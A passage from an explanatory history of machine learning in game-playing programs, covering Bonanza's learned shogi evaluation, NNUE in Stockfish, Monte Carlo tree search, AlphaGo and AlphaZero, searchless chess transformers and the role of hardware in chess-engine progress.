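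The fixed step matters because some weights affect J more than ten million times as strongly as others. If the program changed each weight in proportion to its effect, it would hardly change the weights of rare features.

The full procedure also needs limits on the weights. Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the program's choice of moves, so Hoki and Kaneko fixed the sum of the 13 piece values at 6,500. They added a penalty for the size of every other weight, which kept a weight at zero unless the training games contained enough evidence to change it. Without the penalty, the program's agreement with experts kept rising on the training games but eventually fell on games it had not trained on.

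The version of Bonanza described in a 2014 paper had about 46.7 million weights, most of them for the position of a king together with two other pieces. No position involves more than about 2,800 weights, and after a move the program can update the score by subtracting the weights that no longer apply and adding those that now do. The final stage of learning used about 4.5 million expert moves and took about a week on one workstation. Bonanza then chose the expert's move 37% of the time in games not used for training, after only a shallow search.

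Bonanza played better as its agreement with expert players increased, which had not always been true of Deep Thought. During learning, one version with weights only for single pieces and their positions relative to a king went from winning 11% of its games to winning 59% against GPS Shogi, a strong program with mostly hand-set weights. Both programs searched the same number of positions per move. Weights learned with one-ply searches also worked in deeper ones. The full evaluation won 75 to 85% of its games against a version without the weights for a king and two other pieces, at every depth from 2 to 8 ply.

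The quality of the training games also mattered. When Hoki and Kaneko retrained the program on a similar number of amateur games, it won only 33 to 43% of its games against the version trained mainly on professional games. It tended to do worse when the amateurs were weaker.

### The effect on other shogi programs

Programs with hand-set evaluations won the championship again in 2007 and 2008. GPS Shogi then switched to a variant of Hoki's method and won in 2009, the year Hoki published Bonanza's source code. According to Hoki and Kaneko, every program in the top five from 2009 to 2013 used Hoki's method, a variant of it or a method it had influenced. Luck is unlikely to explain five years of such results, even though a single championship involves few games and the entrants may run on different hardware.

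The method improved chess evaluation much less. Hoki and Kaneko added 39,312 learned weights to Crafty's hand-set evaluation and found only moderate gains in its agreement with strong players and in the number of problems it solved. They had found no published learning method that produced a chess evaluation as strong as the best hand-set ones.

### Why NNUE is fast enough for alpha-beta

Bonanza's evaluation adds up values for arrangements of pieces, and each arrangement has the same value whatever else is on the board. A neural network can take the rest of the position into account, but the large networks that shogi programmers tried needed graphics processors and ran efficiently only when they evaluated many positions at once. Alpha-beta needs one score at a time, because each score may determine which position the program examines next.

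In April 2018 the shogi programmer Yu Nasu proposed a small network that evaluates positions one at a time on an ordinary processor. He called it NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse (Nasu 2018, *EUNN*). The following steps use chess as the example but keep the layer sizes of Nasu's shogi network.

1. **The inputs are sparse.** Each input is 1 if a king stands on a certain square and a certain other piece stands on another, and 0 otherwise. One input might represent a white king on e1 and a white pawn on e2. There are 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs for each king (64 squares for the king, and ten kinds of other piece on 64 squares). A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 of these inputs are 1.
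2. **The first layer only adds.** Each input has 256 weights, one for each unit in the first layer. Since every input is 0 or 1, the program just adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1. For both kings, this takes at most 2 × 30 × 256 = 15,360 additions.
3. **The program updates the first layer after each move.** If White plays a pawn from e2 to e4, one input for each king changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The program subtracts the first input's weights and adds the second's, which takes 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 operations. A capture adds another 512. When a king moves, all the inputs for that king change, and the program recalculates that half of the layer.
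4. **The later layers are small.** The program has to recalculate these for every position, but they have only 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 weights. In Nasu's shogi network, the first layer held 32.1 million weights, more than 99.9% of the total.
5. **The arithmetic uses small integers.** The network limits the output of each unit to the range from 0 to 1, so an 8-bit integer can represent it. The first layer uses 16-bit integers. One instruction on a modern processor can add 16 such numbers at once, so the 1,024 operations for the pawn move take about 64 instructions.

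The first layer has one half for each player, and the program always puts the half for the side to move first in the input to the later layers. This lets the network learn how much having the move is worth.

Nasu chose the layer sizes so that a shogi program could search about as many positions a second as one using the usual weighted sum. The network in Thrun's NeuroChess had been far slower. Nasu's paper explained the design but reported no playing results, which he left to the forthcoming championship.

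### Stockfish replaces its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess program developed by volunteers. By 2020 it was the strongest traditional chess program, with an evaluation that experts had written and tuned over many test games. Its developers added NNUE on August 6, 2020. The first networks were trained on millions of positions scored by moderate-depth searches, so they learned to estimate what a search would find. Samuel had used search to correct his evaluation in the same way.

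Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the network evaluation against the hand-written one. In 60,000 games, with ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 rating points with a margin of error of about 2. In 40,000 longer games on eight processor threads, it gained 89 points.

Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish searched about half as many positions per second with the network. Even if each extra ply only doubled the work, halving the speed would make the search just one ply shallower. Both versions had the same time in the tests, so the gain of about 90 Elo points already accounts for the lost speed. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release to include the network,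 was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11.

The developers kept the old evaluation for some positions where one side was far ahead in material, because it was faster and accuracy mattered less there. They removed it from the development version on July 11, 2023. By then it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, but Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that removing it lowered the engine's rating by only about 2 points, based on three tests of 100,000 games. Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without it. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, rates the old evaluation about 250 points weaker than the network. At that gap, the weaker side would score about 19%.

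The network's training data also changed. For Stockfish 14, the developers combined billions of positions scored by Stockfish with billions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a much larger and slower network. Stockfish would lose most of its speed if it used a network like Leela's at every position. Training on Leela's scores gives Stockfish's small network some of the benefit of the larger one without slowing the search, because Leela scores the positions before the game.

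The developers report these gains for the releases of 2025 and 2026:

| Release | Date | Reported gain | Main changes to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1 | March 30, 2025 | Up to 20 points over version 17 | None announced |
| 18 | January 31, 2026 | Up to 46 points over version 17 | New inputs for threats between pieces |
| 19 | 2026 | Up to 44 points over version 18 | New inputs for pairs of pawns, fewer threat inputs |

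The gains of versions 17.1 and 18 overlap because the developers measured both against version 17. All three figures come from games between versions of Stockfish, so the gains against other programs may differ. The developers also report that Stockfish consistently wins the main computer championships.

On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second, two and a half times the usual figure for Deep Blue. Its developers can train networks on over 100 billion positions scored by Leela. For Stockfish 19, the training data grew to hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network.

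People still help choose the network's inputs. A large community effort produced the threat inputs, which indicate which pieces are under attack. The network could in principle have inferred this from the positions of the pieces, but supplying it directly made the evaluation more accurate.

### What had changed since Samuel

The most obvious change is the amount of data. Samuel trained his signature tables on up to 184,000 book moves, while Buro (2002) trained Logistello on 17 million positions. Logistello used the extra data to fit a more detailed evaluation, so it had about as much data per weight as Samuel had per table entry. Samuel's tables had about 10,000 entries across the six phases of the game, or roughly 18 book moves per entry, and Logistello had about 14 positions per weight. Bonanza had only one expert move for every ten weights, so it relied on the penalty, which left 96% of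 the weights at zero.

Fitting also became much faster. Samuel's training runs took about 10 hours each. By 2021 Stockfish's developers could train a good network with millions of weights in a couple of hours on a graphics processor, then test it in tens of thousands of games.

A detailed evaluation no longer had to be slow. Replacing the hand-written formula with a neural network slowed Stockfish by about as much as increasing the number of evaluation terms from four to sixteen had slowed Samuel's program.

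## Go and AlphaZero: networks that guide the search

Alpha-beta search produced champion programs in Othello, shogi and chess, but never worked well in Go. Go programs improved when programmers replaced alpha-beta with a search that concentrates on promising lines. They overtook the best human players after DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, trained neural networks to guide that search. DeepMind then used the same method to beat Stockfish at chess.

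### Why alpha-beta failed in Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A group of stones comes off the board when it has no empty intersection next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives averages of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, a ten-ply alpha-beta search in Go ends in about 2 trillion positions, about 19,000 times as many as in chess. A 12-ply chess search ends in 3.7 billion positions, and a Go search with that many final positions would cover less than eight ply. Some situations in Go require looking much further ahead, and even beginners may look 60 ply ahead in them.

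The number of moves only partly explains why Go was hard for programs. Backgammon has even more possibilities per ply, yet TD-Gammon played it superbly with a two-ply search because its evaluation was so good. Go programmers had no such evaluation. Counting material alone gives a chess program a useful guide, but in Go all stones are alike and most stay where they are. The score depends on which groups will survive and how much territory they will enclose, and a stone on the far side of the board can affect both. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from game records or self-play.

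### What early learned evaluations achieved

In the early 1990s, the best hand-written Go programs played barely better than a human beginner. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, tried to do better by copying TD-Gammon. Their first network had 40 hidden units and trained by self-play on a 9 × 9 board. It took 659,000 games to play slightly better than Wally, a weak free program.

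They then built into the network the fact that a pattern of stones usually means the same thing wherever it is on the board and whichever color it is. They also had the network predict who would own each point at the end, so that each game provided 81 results to learn from instead of one. A network with these changes and fewer than 500 weights learned to beat a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go, after 3,000 games, although only on the small board and with the program at a low playing level. As with KnightCap, skilled opponents helped. Training against Wally worked better than self-play for about the first 2,000 games, after which the network began to learn Wally's habits and got worse against Many Faces.

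Later programs using temporal-difference learning were not much stronger. NeuroGo used a network designed around Go concepts such as territory, and RLGO used a weighted sum of every possible 3 × 3 pattern of stones. Both reached only weak amateur level.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Another way to evaluate a Go position is to play it out at random. The program makes random moves for both sides until the game ends, records the winner, and repeats this many times. A side's score is the share of these playouts it wins. This requires no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Bernd Brügmann wrote the first such program in 1993, but people did not take it seriously, according to Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*.

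Plain random sampling is inefficient because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of playouts. Measuring a move's winning rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 playouts. The opponent's replies are also random, so the estimate is too high for any move that makes a threat a sensible player would answer.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a growing tree, in a paper titled *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. In its usual form, the method repeats four steps:

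1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the stored tree until it reaches the edge.
2. It adds a new position there.
3. It plays the game out from that position.
4. It adds the result to the totals for every position it passed through.

The program has to decide which move to follow in step 1. It should favor moves that have done well, but also try moves about which it knows little. A common rule, which Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, gives for his own program, picks the move with the highest value of

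W/N + c√(ln t / N)

where N is the number of playouts through the move, W is how many of them it won, t is the number of playouts through all the moves, and c sets how adventurous the search is.

Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 playouts, move B has won 4 of 10, and c is 1. A scores 0.60 + √(4.70/100) = 0.82, and B scores 0.40 + √(4.70/10) = 1.09. The program tries B next, because ten playouts are too few to rule it out. If B keeps winning 40% of the time, its score falls below A's after about 18 more playouts, and the program goes back to A.

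The program backs up average results instead of minimax scores. These averages include weak replies that a good opponent would avoid, but as the search continues, more and more playouts go through the best replies, so the average approaches the minimax value. Under simple conditions, the method provably finds the best move if it runs long enough. It also reduces the main danger of selective search, because a neglected move's bonus keeps growing and the program eventually tries it again.

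Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won the 9 × 9 event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, and another program of this type, MoGo, won on the full board in 2007. By 2015 the best Go programs had reached strong amateur level, helped by simple move-prediction formulas learned from expert games. In chess, alpha-beta programs remained far stronger than programs that used this kind of search.

### AlphaGo's two kinds of network

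DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to improve both the choice of moves to search and the evaluation of positions.

AlphaGo's policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move that a strong player had made. It predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. The team then trained a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, making the moves from games it won more likely and the moves from games it lost less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

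The value network estimates who will win. When the team trained it on complete games from the server, the network memorized the games. Successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network could learn to predict the result by recognizing the game instead of evaluating the position. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and training on one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts in which the policy network chose the moves, and took 15,000 times less computation.

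### The rule for choosing a branch

AlphaGo's search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√T/(1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move so far, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of visits to the move, and T is the number of visits to all the moves. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the program visits the move. In this example T is 100 and c is 1:

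| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The program follows B. If the network had given C a probability of 0.30 as well, C's bonus would have been 1.50 and the program would have followed C. The policy network therefore keeps the search from spending any time on most of Go's 250 moves, without ruling any of them out entirely.

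When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. The version that used this average won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. After the search, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most often.

AlphaGo played better when its search used the original policy network, which imitated people, than when it used the copy improved through self-play, even though the copy was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, which gives the search more good candidates, while self-play trains a network to concentrate on the single best move.

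AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo still learned its first moves from people. Its successor started from random play and used no human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017. AlphaGo Zero had a single network with two outputs, a list of move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result, and it no longer used playouts. Training repeated this loop:

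1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, using AlphaGo's kind of rule to choose branches and the network to evaluate new positions.
2. For each position it records π, the share of visits that each move received. When the game ends it also records the winner z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
3. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large weights. The first part is smallest when v equals the result, and the second when p equals π.
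4. It plays more games with the new network.

Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the search then runs 400 simulations on the first and 1,200 on the second. The targets are 0.25 and 0.75, so training lowers the first probability and raises the second. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, training also raises v towards 1. The next search starts with better guesses, so it wastes less time on poor moves and produces better targets.

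After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. With a gap of 2,130 points, the weaker player would win about one game in 200,000. Such wins are too rare to measure directly, so the figure depends on games against programs of intermediate strength. Even without search, the network was almost as strong as the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 with search. The network had therefore learned much of what the first AlphaGo needed search to find.

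The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Ladders, chases in which one player captures a group by a long series of forced moves, are among the first things people learn in Go, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

### How this differs from Samuel's backed-up scores

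Samuel's checkers player, like AlphaGo Zero, used search to correct its quick judgments. Silver and colleagues acknowledged the connection, noting that temporal-difference learning first appeared in a checkers program. But the two programs used the search results for different purposes.

Samuel's program learned to match the backed-up scores, even if they had little to do with winning. AlphaGo Zero trained its evaluation on the actual winner of each game, which corresponds to TD(λ) with λ = 1. The search influenced these results only by choosing the moves. It was used directly to train the move probabilities, which then guided the next search, a kind of learning that Samuel had done by hand.

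Like Samuel's program, AlphaGo Zero had a safeguard against adopting an evaluation that had won by luck. A new network began to supply the training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, which an equally strong network would do only about 2% of the time. AlphaGo Zero also avoided repeating similar games, a problem that had hurt KnightCap's self-play. It chose the first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, and added noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search.

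### AlphaZero and Stockfish

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess, shogi and Go with few changes. It predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. It did not use the symmetry of the Go board, and it always played with the latest network, without the 55% test. People supplied the rules of each game but no features, piece values or openings.

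It was unclear whether this would work in chess. A network that detects the same local patterns all over the board suits Go, where a pattern usually means the same thing everywhere. In chess, a pawn behaves differently on its second rank and its seventh, and a queen can cross the board in one move.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a first match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8. The team reported a longer match a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science*. Both versions of AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks.

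| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero won, drew, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's computer | 64 threads, 1 GB of memory for stored positions | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's speed | 80,000 positions a second | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's speed | 70 million positions a second | 60 million |
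| Chips used in training | 5,000 TPUs to play games, 64 newer ones to train the network | 5,000 and 16 |

AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours and passed Stockfish after four. Those four hours, which news reports repeated, used 5,000 TPUs, the equivalent of more than two years of computing on one TPU. In the matches reported in *Science*, AlphaZero also won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

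### The objections to the match

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the 2017 results "not particularly meaningful" by themselves, in a statement that Pineta copied to the Lichess forum (*Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognize critical moments and spend extra time on them, but a fixed minute per move made that useless. According to chess24, critics also complained about the small memory for stored positions and the unusual number of cores.

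The second match addressed most of these complaints. Both programs could manage their own time, and Stockfish ran on as many cores as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main computer championship. AlphaZero also won by a large margin against the newest development version of Stockfish as of January 2018 and against a version with a strong opening book.

People still disagreed about whether the hardware was fair. Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero needs them or something similar, so no single computer is fair to both. Silver and colleagues ran each program on the hardware it was designed for. AlphaZero still won when they cut its thinking time to a tenth of Stockfish's. This answers the objection unless AlphaZero's hardware more than made up for the tenfold cut in time.

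AlphaZero was clearly stronger than Stockfish 8, since luck cannot explain 155 wins against 6 losses. But its margin was smaller than the publicity suggested. AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second, equivalent to leads of about 100 and 50 rating points. Fairer conditions in the second match probably explain part of the drop, though longer thinking times also tend to produce more draws, which bring the scores closer together.

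The best independent check came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. Volunteers around the world supplied the computing power for its training. Leela beat Stockfish 106–94 in the final of a Chess.com championship that began in March 2020, as reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. It won 19 of the 26 games that were not drawn.

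### Averaging or minimax

AlphaZero's designers argued that their search suited neural networks better than alpha-beta did because it averages the network's scores. Those scores contain errors that are hard to predict, and averaging lets the errors cancel. Alpha-beta uses minimax, which always picks the best-looking score, so it tends to pick positions whose errors happen to be large.

Suppose 100 positions are all even, and the network's score for each is typically off by 0.1, independently of the others. The highest score will be about 0.25, but the average will usually be within 0.02 of zero. Real errors cancel less well, because a network tends to make the same mistake in similar positions.

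On this basis, Silver and colleagues questioned the common belief that alpha-beta was inherently better for chess and shogi. Their results showed that alpha-beta was not the only way to build a champion, but not that neural networks required a different search, because Stockfish 8 had no network. Stockfish has combined alpha-beta with a neural network since 2020 and has become much stronger. Alpha-beta can evidently work well despite a network's errors if the network is fast enough to allow a deep search.

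### Chess without explicit search

AlphaGo Zero's network was a strong player without search, so a better network might not need search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 search each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

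The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a free chess site, but only 2299 against other programs there. The team offered three possible reasons: programs play on in lost positions where people resign, people and programs rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and the network's occasional tactical mistakes may do more damage against programs.

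The program also used some search. The network predicted a chance of winning near 100% for both quick and slow wins, and the program sometimes made aimless moves without finishing the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore checked them with Stockfish and played the one Stockfish rated highest.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs with and without search, with these ratings:

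| Program | Network only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's 2024 network | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, at the setting that produced the training scores | – | 2711 |

The first two rows show each program using its value network to compare the positions after every legal move, and then with a search of 400 simulations added. That small search raised AlphaZero's rating by about 480 points and Leela's by 440. The 2024 network was rated 412 points below the program used to train it, so it would score about 9% against that program. Larger versions of the network were stronger, but the team did not know whether size alone would ever close the gap.

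The experiment shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but not that learning can do without search, because searches produced all 15.3 billion training scores. The searching was done before the game instead of during it, much as Chinook's endgame databases were computed in advance. Unlike the databases, the network gives approximate answers.

Leela's developers have since built stronger transformers, the same general type of network. *Amortized Planning* itself reports that Leela's transformers outperform DeepMind's at similar sizes with less computation, because their design is specific to chess. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and the Leela team show one of them recognizing a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down. Fortresses are difficult for a search because it keeps finding that one side has extra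 material and never reaches the end of the game.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) credits a later Leela network, BT4, with grandmaster strength from its move probabilities alone. The test games it reports are weaker evidence, because the 5–0 result came against a single player rated a little over 2100, which is below master level. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network that learned from Stockfish 17 and had to find moves in positions unlike those in its training.

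Language models, which learn from text that includes many game records, can also play chess without a search. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on game records until it produced plausible moves. In DeepMind's 2024 tests, a later OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of a set of chess puzzles, while the 270-million-weight network solved 95.4%. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is now several generations old, so its rating is a poor guide to how well current models play. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general-purpose language models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. The tournament ranked the models only against each other, so it doesn't show how they compare with chess programs.

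### Stockfish and Leela in recent tournaments

After adopting its own network in 2020, Stockfish pulled ahead of Leela again. The two met in six consecutive TCEC finals, each of 100 games. Blass (2026), in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, lists Leela's scores:

| Season | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 24 | 52 | 48 |
| 25 | 52 | 48 |
| 26 | 57 | 43 |
| 27 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
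| 28 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Over all six finals, Stockfish scored 56%, a lead of about 40 rating points. In Season 28, which ended in September 2025, it won 36 games, lost 21 and drew 43, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Leela lost one of those games by running out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug.

These results reflect more than the difference between two kinds of search. Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish on ordinary ones, and Stockfish's small network learns from positions that Leela has scored. The format of an event also affects who wins. Leela finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in a shorter event, according to Chessdom's report *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*. The two scored equally against each other, but Stockfish dropped more points against weaker programs.

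Reckless took Leela's usual place in the Season 29 final in April 2026. Like Stockfish, Reckless combines alpha-beta with a small, fast network. Stockfish won 59–41, its twelfth consecutive season title according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the qualifying division, though over too few games to mean much, and had scored more than Reckless's 41 points in each of the previous six finals.

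## Computing power, training data and research incentives as explanations

Programs with hand-set evaluations stayed ahead in chess until 2017, nearly sixty years after Samuel reported that his checkers player had learned to beat him. One common explanation is that computers were too slow for learning. Another is that tournaments led programmers to work on fast search because it brought quick results. Both explanations are partly right. More recently, Richard Sutton has argued that search and learning belong together because both make good use of growing computing power, and that the main divide was between these two methods and reliance on human knowledge.

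### How much of the progress came from hardware

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings for chess programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The computing power that programs used grew by a factor of about 10⁸. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 rating points, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. Programmers were also finding better methods during these decades, and a correlation cannot separate their contribution from that of faster hardware. The 88% therefore includes much of the gain from better programming, which is not confined to the remaining 12%.

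In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades. She attributed only about half of this progress to faster hardware and found a similar split in Go, though she called the chess estimates very noisy. An earlier calculation had credited faster machines with all of the improvement between 1978 and 1989, which Grace thought implausible because it left no room for better software. The best program of 2006, Rybka 1.1, rated about 200 points below a later version of Rybka on equivalent hardware.

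A better test is to change the hardware and keep the program the same. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two matches. The first measures how little computing power the new program needs to beat the old one running on its original hardware. The second measures how much extra computing power the old program needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware. The results may differ greatly. In Christiano's invented example, the new program needs 1% of the old machine's computing power, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's. Programmers write for the computers they have, so some of their improvements help only on bigger machines. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few improvements of this kind may also explain much of the measured gain in training efficiency for current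 AI models.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, slowed down Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-set evaluation and no neural network. The slowed versions played thousands of games against faster ones and older programs. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, a rating of 2850, at 68 million instructions a second. A 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run about 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary computer could therefore have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. The results implied that better algorithms were equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power.

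These figures depend on several conversions, from positions searched to processor speeds and then to years. Matches between versions of the same program also tend to exaggerate rating gaps. That would make the slowed-down Stockfish look weaker than it was, so it does not undermine the conclusion. A more serious problem is that nobody could have written Stockfish 8 in 1994. Its developers tuned it over many test games on much faster computers, so modern hardware had already contributed to the program before hippke slowed it down.

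The reverse experiment, running an old engine on new hardware, was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was much weaker but not by how much. Its rating on 1990s hardware implied about one draw in 2,200 games.

In a match between two versions of Stockfish, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times as fast in the same period. The post attributes 30 to 50% of the progress to hardware. Counting in doublings gives a similar answer. Better software contributed five doublings of speed and faster hardware three, so hardware's share was 38%. Both figures come from fast games only. Stockfish 13 also had a neural network, so part of the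 software's contribution came from learning.

Faster machines therefore explain much of the progress, but hand-built chess programs could also have become much stronger on 1990s hardware, so it was worthwhile for programmers to keep working on them.

### The cost of playing and the cost of training

A learned evaluation needs computing time for training and for every position the program evaluates during a game. In chess, the computing needed during play may not have been the main obstacle. Leela Chess Zero loses more strength on slow processors than Stockfish 8 does, but *Measuring hardware overhang* still estimates its rating at about 3000 on a Pentium 200, a home processor of the mid-1990s. Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing to reach the same level. The estimate for Leela is an extrapolation, and larger networks might not have run on such a machine at all. It still suggests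 that a home computer of Deep Blue's time could have run a network good enough to beat Kasparov, if someone had been able to train one.

Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power to play Go against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used to play chess against Kasparov. AlphaGo had roughly 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times as powerful.

The figures already given for Samuel's checkers player and AlphaZero allow a rough comparison of training costs. The table counts 10 hours on Samuel's one machine and nine hours on the 5,000 TPUs that played AlphaZero's training games. It assumes that each TPU searched as fast in training as in the 2018 match:

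| | Samuel's program | AlphaZero (chess) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine hours | 10 | 45,000 |
| Positions per second on each machine | 110 | 15,000 |
| Positions examined | 4 million | 2.4 trillion |

AlphaZero examined about 600,000 times as many positions as Samuel's program. Samuel's machine would have needed about 700 years to examine that many, even with his simple formula, and a network requires far more arithmetic per position. AlphaZero's training also took much more machine time than its play. A game in which it thinks for three hours on four TPUs takes 12 machine hours, so the training took about as much machine time as 3,700 such games.

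Learning chess from random play with a large network took this much computation, but other kinds of learning took far less. Tesauro trained TD-Gammon in the early 1990s, and Bonanza's final stage of learning needed only one workstation. Slow computers explain why nobody built AlphaZero in the 1970s, but they do not fully explain why Deep Blue's designers still set most of its weights by hand in 1997.

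A shortage of training data explains some of the rest, since the Deep Thought team had few expert games for tuning and the Chinook team had none in machine-readable form. Large databases of chess games had become available by the time of *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a set of statements for a conference panel. In it, Hsu wrote that capable chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation several times without significant improvement, and had occasionally made it worse. He wanted people to tell the program which features were important and let statistical methods set most of the weights from these databases. But hand tuning continued in Deep Blue despite the better data.

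Recorded human games make up little of the training data for today's strongest programs, and computers generate most of it. AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself, and Stockfish learns from positions scored by Leela. These methods were therefore short of data only when computing power was too limited to generate it.

### Whether tournaments steered research towards brute force

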